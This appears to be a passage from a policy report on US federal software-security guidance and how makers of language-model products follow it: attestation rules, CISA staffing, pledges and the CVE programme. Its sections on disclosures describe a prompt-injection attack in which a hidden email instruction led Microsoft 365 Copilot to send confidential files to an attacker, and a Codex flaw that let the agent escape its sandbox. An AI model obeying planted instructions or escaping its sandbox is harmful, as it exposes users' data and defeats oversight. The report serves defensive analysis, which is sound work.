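So far the government's effort fits the pessimistic reading better. The White House's launch statement covers finding, ranking and patching flaws, but not building software with fewer of them. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". Patching is reasonable for software already in use, since hospitals and power companies can't wait for a redesign.

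Gold Eagle could do more for prevention with the information it already collects. If it published how many confirmed flaws of each type it received for each manufacturer, buyers could see which manufacturers kept making the same mistake. It would have to withhold the figures until patches were available and account for manufacturers that report more flaws because they search harder. A manufacturer with 200 SQL injection reports would then have a stronger reason to prevent that type of flaw instead of fixing each one separately.

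## Must anyone follow the guidance, and which agency leads?

No AI company has to follow the guidance merely because CISA or NIST published it. The government came closest to making it compulsory with a purchasing rule, which it issued in September 2022 and withdrew in January 2026. Under that rule, federal agencies could use a company's software only after the company signed a statement about how it develops it. An agency may still require such a statement by contract.

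No single agency leads on the security of language models. NIST's testing centre has become the main federal contact for the companies that make them, while CISA has lost about a third of its staff.

### How federal purchasing gave the SSDF some force

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, and federal agencies were among the customers who installed it. In May 2021, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028. In it, he told NIST to identify practices that make the software supply chain more secure. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to make agencies comply with them.

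OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), issued as memo M-22-18 on 14 September 2022, allowed agencies to use outside software only if the producer attested that it followed practices from NIST's guidance. The rule applied to software developed after that date, and to older software once it had a major new version. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could identify the gap, explain how it was limiting the risk, and draw up a plan to close the gap. If the agency was satisfied, it could still use the software. For critical products, the agency could require an outside assessment.

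The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that a common form was meant to give the government one standard way to evaluate its suppliers after SolarWinds. CISA wrote it, and released it with OMB on 11 March 2024, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024). As CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set out, the chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign. That person attested that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of these practices from the SSDF:

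- It separates the systems on which it develops and builds software, protects them with multi-factor authentication, and monitors them.
- It makes a good-faith effort to secure its own code and outside components, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps a record of where its code and components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and accepts reports from outsiders.

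CISA warned on the form that wilfully giving false or misleading information may be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001. An executive who signed while knowing that the company's build systems had no multi-factor authentication would risk prosecution. But a company that signed honestly and then sold a product with a serious flaw would not have lied, and phrases in the form such as "good-faith effort" would make many false statements hard to prove. By signing, the company also promised to tell its federal customers if it stopped following the practices.

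The attestation requirement applied to agencies, not companies. In 2024 the law firm Wiley's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* noted that the council that oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, had not yet released its proposed rule on attestation. Without that rule, attestation remained an internal agency requirement outside the wider purchasing process. A software company could refuse to sign without breaking the law, although it could lose the sale.

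### What the signature meant for a chatbot

OMB's 2022 memo didn't mention AI, but it defined software to include cloud-based applications and any product containing software. It therefore covered language-model products as ordinary software. A company that sold an agency a chatbot for answering questions about benefits had to sign the same form as a company that sold it a payroll program.

The agency learned very little about the model from the signature. CISA released the form four months before NIST published SP 800-218A, and the form has no questions about weights, training data or prompt injection. The company attested to its practices for the code it had developed, but weights aren't code in the usual sense. The agency could learn that the company guarded its build servers and scanned the program around the chatbot, but not how often a planted instruction could make the chatbot reveal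 somebody's benefit record.

The exemptions left further gaps. Components made by other companies didn't need a separate attestation, and these probably included the chatbot's underlying model if another firm had trained it. The company selling the chatbot still had to record where the model came from and try to manage its vulnerabilities, but the firm that trained the model didn't have to sign an attestation unless it also sold software to the government. CISA's form also exempted free, publicly available software, which would include an open-weight model that an agency downloaded.

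The rule could arguably be read more broadly, because OMB had told agencies to comply with NIST's guidance and any later updates to it, and SP 800-218A could be considered an update. In practice, though, a company had to sign only what was on the form.

### From checking the signatures to dropping them

By January 2025 the Biden administration had decided that signatures were not enough. Four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which the White House issued as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He complained that some suppliers commit to good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". His order would have added checks:

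1. OMB would recommend contract terms requiring companies to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting records and a list of their civilian agency customers.
2. The officials responsible for the FAR would amend it to make this a contractual duty.
3. CISA would check that every attestation was complete, and continuously compare a sample with the supporting records.
4. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by company and software version. The director could also refer failures to the Attorney General.

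Biden also wanted OMB to add practices from the next version of the SSDF to its purchasing requirements. Elsewhere in the order, he told several agencies to prioritize research on the security of AI-generated code and on how to design secure AI systems.

President Donald Trump removed the whole checking process on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). If each body had taken all the time Biden allowed, CISA would have started its checks in July at the earliest, so nobody found out whether they would work. Trump kept the revision of the SSDF but removed the step that would have added the new practices to purchasing requirements. He also dropped the two research priorities on AI, but kept an instruction to defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include flaws in AI software in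 their existing processes for handling vulnerabilities.

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as a change of direction. Earlier administrations had tried to give the federal government more responsibility for cybersecurity, whereas Trump sought to spread that responsibility among companies or remove it altogether.

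The form remained in force for seven months after the plan to check it ended. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. It rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 update, ending the uniform attestation requirement. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and must write its own policies for assuring their security. The memo does not mention AI.

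### Was mandatory attestation worth keeping?

OMB called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) added that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors.

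OMB's objection to a uniform form applies strongly to language models, because the same questions can't suit both a payroll program and an agent that reads email from strangers. An agency that writes its own requirements can ask how the model was tested, which the form did not cover.

OMB was less convincing about the burden. CISA had estimated that gathering the information and filling in the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, not counting any security work a company had to do before it could sign honestly. OMB gave no estimate of its own. It also gave no evidence that agencies would do better on their own, so its replacement is as unproven as the form was. It could have dealt with insecure hardware by adding a rule for hardware.

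The main argument for a uniform rule is that it gives small agencies bargaining power. An agency with two security specialists can't easily make a large software company answer its questions, but it could cite a rule that applied to the whole government. The rule also required a senior person at the company to sign its claims, in keeping with CISA's principle that security should be led from the top.

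A single form may even have been easier for companies. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach, with each agency developing its own requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) likewise notes that agencies' requirements for software vendors might change. A company that sells to 20 agencies could face 20 different sets of questions, which would be unlikely to reduce its paperwork.

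Both administrations recognised that a signed statement doesn't make software secure. Biden wanted a sample of the statements checked, while Trump stopped requiring them. Biden's plan was probably better, because a company that expects its records to be checked has a reason to keep them accurate. But CISA would have had to do the checking, and it was losing staff quickly by the time Trump cancelled the plan.

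### What an agency can still demand

Under M-26-05, an agency may keep using CISA's form. It may also require vendors to provide an SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the running system. OMB referred agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices" for further options. It didn't name SP 800-218A, but an agency can still cite it in a contract.

The agency buying the benefits chatbot could therefore ask for much more than the old form did, including a record of how the company checked its training data, the results of repeated prompt-injection tests, and notice before the company changes the model. The company would have to meet those terms once it signed the contract. But OMB doesn't require any agency to ask for them, and an agency in a hurry to adopt AI may prefer not to.

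Like the voluntary Gold Eagle clearinghouse, another federal measure from 2026 deals mainly with flaws in products already in use. In November the White House listed a requirement that federal agencies fix certain particularly dangerous vulnerabilities within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. That requirement binds the agencies using a product, whereas secure by design would put the duty on its maker.

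### Secure by design in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration kept the phrase "secure by design", using it in a heading of *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). Under that heading, the White House warned that malicious inputs, such as data poisoning and privacy attacks, can make AI systems perform badly. It said the government must protect the AI systems it relies on, especially for national security, and that promoting secure AI should be "a core activity of the U.S. government".

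The heading contains only two assignments:

- The Defense Department, with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, should keep refining its own frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Defense Department and NIST's centre, should publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

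The two assignments concern the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use, so they are much narrower than CISA's programme, which was meant to protect every customer. The White House didn't ask companies that sell to military and intelligence agencies to improve their products for everyone, though they may do so.

The White House went further in the plan's section on critical infrastructure, saying that any AI used in safety-critical or homeland security work should be secure by design and should detect changes in its own performance and signs of attack. It asked the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, to issue guidance to companies on AI vulnerabilities and to lead a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI. In these parts of the plan, the White House named CISA only as the owner of incident-response playbooks that needed updating for AI, though CISA would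 be an obvious choice to write the guidance and run the centre.

CyberScoop described the plan as building on CISA's campaign under Biden. It reported that some people had praised the campaign for getting companies to agree on shared principles, while others dismissed it as "a pinky promise". That criticism applies to the plan too, because it includes no way to hold a commercial AI company to the principle.

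### What CISA has lost

CISA's decline began early in Trump's second term. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including about half the full-time staff. The report relied on an unnamed source, and officials were still deciding the details. By June, about 1,000 people had left, nearly a third of the workforce, according to an Axios report cited by IBTimes UK. About 600 of them had accepted a buyout. The two leaders of the secure-by-design campaign had resigned that spring, and virtually all senior officials had left, according to an internal memo.

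Jack Cable, who had helped run the pledge, told Axios, "I've personally seen how CISA has lost its very best." ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* reports that political appointees asked CISA in 2025 to secretly obtain and hack a voting machine. Staff replied that this was impossible, partly because the people who could have done it had just been laid off. They also had good reasons to refuse, since the appointees didn't want the manufacturer to hear about any flaws. But an agency that wants to check manufacturers' claims needs people who can take a product apart.

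The administration has since been hiring while proposing cuts. For fiscal year 2026, the White House wanted to eliminate 1,083 of CISA's 3,732 positions. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. Yet the administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate about 867 positions and cut funding by $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. ProPublica puts the proposed funding cut at $700 million, with perhaps 900 layoffs.

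On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the White House didn't say how this would change CISA's total headcount. Six days earlier, figures cited at a Senate hearing had put CISA nearly 1,000 employees below its January 2025 level. Another 400 hires would leave it about 600 below that level if the hearing figure already counted the 200 new staff, or about 400 below if it didn't.

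CISA's defenders say a smaller agency need not be a weaker one. The administration says restructuring will return CISA to its core work of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. Nick Andersen, the acting director, said he was trying to get "the right people in the right roles right now" rather than reach a particular headcount. Michael LoSapio, the Palantir security chief whom Trump nominated to lead CISA, told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." He promised to study the agency's gaps and ask for more money if it needed it.

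LoSapio is right that spending is a poor measure of security, as CISA itself told software companies in 2023. But fewer people can't do all the same work, and CISA has already stopped some of it. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has scaled back its help to the operators of critical infrastructure. At the hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin objected to proposed cuts to the programmes that warn utilities and states about threats. Five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee had complained in August that Congress didn't know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). They asked Congress's audit office to find out what the agency can no longer do (Geller, 2026; DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

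On 26 October 2026, CISA published a strategy for the years to 2030, in which it promised to concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which draws on several press reports, says software security is still among CISA's tasks but AI gets little attention in the strategy. CISA will begin reviewing its services by late December and produce a plan for carrying out the strategy by late April 2027. Until at least then, software companies won't know how much of the secure-by-design work CISA intends to continue.

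### Who does what now

The Commerce Department has made NIST's centre, now called CAISI, the AI industry's main federal contact for testing and related research. The centre made testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026. Its agreements are voluntary, so it can examine some models closely but cannot stop a company from selling them. In the AI Action Plan, the White House also asked the centre to lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks and to look for backdoors in foreign ones.

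NSA has its own AI security centre and has led the writing of some joint guides on AI. CISA co-signed the practices for handling training incidents in October 2026, so the staff cuts have not ended its work on AI. But producing a joint guide takes far fewer people than checking what hundreds of companies did after signing a pledge.

| Body | Its part in securing language models | What it can require |
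|---|---|---|
| NIST | Writes the SSDF, SP 800-218A and the controls for AI systems | Nothing by itself |
| NIST's centre (CAISSI) | Tests models, works with developers and helps industry write standards | What a developer has agreed to |
| CISA | Advises makers and users of software, and sorts reports for Gold Eagle | Action by federal civilian agencies, but not by AI companies |
| NSA | Advises the owners of national security systems and defence contractors, and writes joint guides | Security measures for national security systems |
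| OMB | Sets rules for how agencies manage and buy technology | Action by agencies |
| Each federal agency | Decides which AI products to buy and on what terms | Whatever its supplier accepts in the contract |

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which may overlap with several of these bodies. It is meant to address AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive, and will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role in the project.

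The omission matters because CISA is supposed to be the national coordinator for critical infrastructure. A power company worried about an AI agent in its control room could now reasonably call CISA, NIST's centre or the new force. CISA might still join the force or supply much of its expertise, so its absence from one announcement doesn't prove the White House has excluded it. In late November the White House said it would move its own cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, to integrate the government's cybersecurity programmes. The White House will have to decide which of these bodies an AI company should listen to when their advice differs.

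## Do makers of language-model products follow the guidance?

Makers of language-model products follow some of the guidance, but outsiders can't tell how much. Microsoft and Google signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed it by September 2025, although both have since gained a formal role in assigning identifiers to flaws in their own products. Public records show what these companies have promised and some of what they do. The records rarely show whether the products became safer, and they can't show that the guidance caused any improvement.

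### Promises, practices and results

Supporting secure by design, practicing it and showing results are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a company that praises multi-factor authentication has stated its support. A company that requires every administrator to use it has a practice, which a customer can check by trying to log in with only a password. To show a result, the company would have to report that intruders took over fewer accounts after the change.

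Much of the public evidence about AI developers consists of statements of support. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the joint guidelines of November 2023, but that doesn't mean they follow them. Roth reports in *The biggest names in AI have teamed up to promote AI security* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined a new industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, in July 2024 to share information on "secure-by-design" AI. Their membership doesn't show customers how ChatGPT or Gemini deals with a stolen password.

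A developer could be more specific by citing SP 800-218A task by task. If it claimed to carry out PS.1.3, the task on protecting weights, a buyer could ask who has access to the weights and when the developer last reviewed that access. Citing the task still wouldn't prove that the protection works.

### Who signed the pledge

The first 68 companies to sign CISA's Secure by Design pledge, in May 2024, included Google, Microsoft, Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. By September 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies, including several that sell protection for AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though any of them may have signed since.

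CISA's pledge covers products that organisations use over the internet, including the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean that a company rejects the pledge's goals. Apple, for example, congratulated CISA on the pledge but didn't sign it.

Buyers can also infer less about a company's language models from its signature on CISA's Secure by Design pledge than they might think. None of the pledge's seven goals mentions model weights, training data or prompt injection. CISA lets a company start with some of its products and publish a plan for the others. Microsoft could therefore make good progress on its cloud services before starting on its AI assistant, Copilot.

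In the public hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded far more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although Google had signed the pledge and Anthropic had not. This is one of the few measured results that bear on these companies. It doesn't count against the pledge, which never asked signatories to resist that kind of attack. But a buyer who used CISA's list of signatories to choose whichever of the two models was harder to hijack would have chosen Gemini.

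### What four companies have on record

The evidence on the four companies varies in quality. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page links to signatories' published accounts of their own work, and CISA says that listing a company doesn't mean it vouches for the company's security. OpenAI (2025) set out its rules on CVE numbers in a policy dated 20 November. The date Anthropic became able to assign CVE numbers comes from *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). That article appears to be machine-written, so the date is worth checking against the CVE programme's list of partners. The count of Anthropic's flaws comes from an independent index, *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*.

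| Company | Pledge | Practices on record | What a buyer should still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed by May 2024 | In June 2025 CISA listed its one-year progress report and a notice telling organisations to turn on multi-factor authentication by 15 October 2024. | Which of these measures cover Copilot? |
| Google | Signed by May 2024 | CISA listed no progress report from it in June 2025. | Has it published one elsewhere, and does it cover Gemini? |
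| OpenAI | Not on the list in September 2025 | Since November 2025 at the latest, OpenAI has assigned CVE numbers to some flaws in its products. | Does it tell customers about flaws that it fixes on its own servers? |
| Anthropic | Not on the list in September 2025 | It has been able to number flaws in its own products since 28 July 2026, according to Callahan. | How quickly does it fix flaws that outsiders report? |

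A missing entry means that no record was found in that place on that date. The company may still have done the work. Google, the clearest case, had no report on CISA's progress page, but CISA credited it in a separate account of the campaign with initiatives "directly aligned with the pledge". In June 2025, a month after the first signatories' year ended, the progress page listed only ten of the more than 250 companies that had signed.

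Microsoft's notice is good evidence of a practice because it includes a deadline that customers could see. But it concerns an organisation's Microsoft account in general and doesn't show how many accounts intruders took over before and after the deadline.

Checking two of the pledge's other goals requires a closer look at each product. One is to give customers logs that help them detect an intruder. A buyer can use a trial account to check whether an AI assistant's basic plan records who logged in, which documents the assistant opened and which tools it used. The other goal is to reduce a whole class of flaw. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, published a report on its work towards this goal, and CISA's page links to it. An AI developer could publish a similar report on the ordinary code in its products, for instance on how it removed command injection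 from a coding agent, without promising to end prompt injection.

### How OpenAI handles reports and numbers

OpenAI publishes enough about how it handles flaws to allow a comparison with the advice CISA and its allies gave in July 2026. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, which meets their standard. It may pay researchers through its bug bounty programme, credits those who want credit, and keeps a public page of CVE records. Researchers must keep a flaw confidential while OpenAI works on a fix, and the two sides then agree on when to publish.

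OpenAI's help page refers researchers to a separate disclosure policy that explains how to ask for permission to test and which kinds of testing are in scope. A buyer checking OpenAI against CISA's pledge can look in that policy for a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers is narrower than the agencies' advice in two ways. The agencies want companies to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their own staff discover, but OpenAI's policy covers only flaws found outside its normal internal security work. OpenAI also generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, and not to flaws on its own servers. The policy is eight months older than the agencies' guide.

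The flaw CVE-2025-59532 fits OpenAI's rules. An error in how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, set up file paths could let the agent get round its sandbox, the restricted area where it is supposed to work. Codex runs on the customer's computer, so the customer needs to know which version contains the fix.

OpenAI's policy excludes false answers and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and sends reports of them to other channels. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI also has a safety bounty programme for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and it covers prompt injection by third parties and data theft. This is a sensible way to encourage reports of problems that are hard to assign CVE numbers. But a report to a bounty programme may stay between the researcher and the company, so customers may not be able to look it up as they can a CVE record.

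### Why fewer CVEs may not mean a safer product

*Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counts 39 published CVEs for Anthropic's products. One is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and five have publicly available attack code. OpenAI's products had at least three CVEs in 2025. CISA and its partners warned in 2023 against using CVE totals as a score. The warning applies here because a company that distributes more software or attracts more researchers will have more records, even if its products are just as secure.

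Industry-wide CVE totals are also a misleading measure of safety. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before April. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities by itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their models to search important software. Most of the increase probably came from people finding old flaws faster, because the quality of programmers' work is unlikely to have fallen that much in two months.

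A more useful comparison would cover one type of product, such as coding agents, and record how long each company took to fix a flaw after somebody reported it. It would also separate flaws each company found itself from those that outsiders or attackers found first.

### The Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal information from Copilot by sending someone an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with confidential files and send some of the files' contents to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything.

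Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, about four months after the report. In June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. It told customers that they didn't have to do anything and that the flaw hadn't affected any of them before the fix.

Microsoft's disclosure of the Copilot vulnerability was a fairly good example of the transparency that CISA asks for. Microsoft could have said nothing, because customers had no update to install, but it published a record that anyone can find. Customers used Copilot for four months without knowing about the risk, but that is hard to avoid, since an early announcement would also have told attackers. The disclosure was less helpful to an organisation that wanted to check for itself whether its data had leaked, which would require logs of what Copilot had read and where it had sent information.

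Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw on OpenAI's servers generally wouldn't get a CVE number. The case for giving it one is stronger, because customers need to know whether somebody could have read their data, and outsiders can't count prompt-injection flaws that companies fix without a public record. The policy is still reasonable in one respect, since CVE records mainly help customers work out what to patch, and here they have nothing to patch. OpenAI could tell customers about the flaw in an ordinary notice, but that would be harder to find and compare than a CVE record.

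### AI companies in the CVE programme

CISA pays for the CVE programme, and MITRE runs it. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign most of the numbers that identify flaws, each within an agreed area. A software company that becomes one can usually number flaws in its own products without waiting for another organisation.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's work on vulnerability response, told a conference in Arizona on 14 April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. She was speaking days after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and said that some AI tools find real flaws while others may find things of less value. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that an official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, named Anthropic as a possible CVE numbering authority. OpenAI had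 already become one by 20 November 2025.

Anthropic followed on 28 July. The role, as Callahan describes it, covers only software that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes, so it doesn't let the company assign a number to a flaw in the Linux kernel, for example. Callahan still presents it as a way to deal with the thousands of flaws Anthropic's models have found in other people's software.

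For that, the CVE programme has created a separate pilot. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that it will let selected AI companies number flaws that they find with their own models. The rules are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which doesn't name any participants. Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw in a free program for editing images:

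1. The company reproduces the flaw, and a person confirms that it is real.
2. It checks whether the program's maker is a numbering authority. If so, the AI company may not assign the number.
3. Otherwise, it tells the maker, which can choose any authority to number the flaw. If none has done so after 72 hours, the AI company may assign a number and publish the record.
4. It records the type of weakness and the affected versions, and suggests a fix where it can.

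Seventy-two hours is very short for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. The rules also tell companies to warn makers before going public and to limit how long attackers know of an unpatched flaw, so a company that took those instructions seriously would often wait longer.

Parts of the pilot fit secure by design well. The programme suggests that companies ask their models whether a risky function should have been on by default. It also expects the companies to help makers who want to know whether they could block a much broader class of bad input than the one the model found. Answering these questions could help makers use a bug report to improve a product's design. The pilot will last six months before a formal review, so its results probably won't be available until 2027.

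Human checking may limit how much the pilot can do. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed about 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, more than half of them without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. The findings had received 230 CVE numbers. Anthropic says human review is what slows the process down.

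Anthropic's reporting of flaws in other makers' products is useful, but buyers shouldn't treat it as evidence about Claude, because a company can be excellent at this work and still leave flaws in its own products. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* likewise announces a policy for reporting flaws in other makers' software.

The CVE programme is taking in AI companies while it struggles with the volume of vulnerability records. It published 48,171 records in 2025, and in April a Cisco engineer, Jerry Gamblin, predicted about 70,000 for 2026. More than 67,000 had appeared by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). That month CISA proposed measuring the programme's quality partly by the number and variety of active numbering authorities. Adding AI companies as authorities would improve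 those measures, but customers would benefit only if the companies' records were accurate and complete.

Cerkovnik told a security conference in August that the programme may also need people with AI expertise among its leaders. She used the pilot to argue that Congress should not define too precisely how the programme works. Two House Democrats had proposed an amendment that would write the programme into law with a 15-member board, but the amendment didn't reach a vote.

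### Did the guidance cause any of this?

In its account of the secure-by-design campaign, CISA wrote that the movement had "ignited tangible improvements" and gave Google and Microsoft as examples. But a company's practices can match the guidance without resulting from it. When Microsoft signed the pledge, it said that CISA's work closely matched its own Secure Future Initiative, which already existed. In its statement of support, GitHub cited its existing requirement for two-factor login and its role as a CVE numbering authority.

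The pledge's terms make it hard to tell which work the pledge prompted. CISA asks a company that already meets a goal to describe publicly how it does so. That is a good rule because other companies can copy the method, but it means that a progress report may describe work that began long before the pledge launched in May 2024.

Companies have other reasons to adopt the same practices. Large customers ask for them, and a serious breach can do more than any guide to persuade a board. The law may require them too. According to Help Net Security, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to publish a disclosure policy. An American AI company that sells there would need one even without CISA's guidance.

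Anthropic's new role in the CVE programme is probably the best evidence that CISA's persuasion has had an effect, because it came 15 weeks after Cerkovnik's speech. But Anthropic may have applied before she spoke, and it had its own strong reason to join, since its models were finding flaws faster than people could process them. OpenAI became a CVE numbering authority without either the speech or the pledge.

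Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. For example, a dated design document might show that engineers had planned to leave audit logs out of the basic plan and changed their minds because of the pledge. Without such documents, a researcher would have to compare companies, as with the pledge in general. A fair comparison group would be hard to find because there are so few large AI developers, and they all sell to many of the same customers.

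CISA doesn't enforce the pledge or check whether companies keep it, but an independent audit could at least establish whether they do, whatever their reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, said when the pledge began that it looked forward to tracking progress against it. For language-model products, an auditor could start with a few ordinary business accounts, test the default login settings, see which logs are included in the basic price, and time the company's response to a real flaw.
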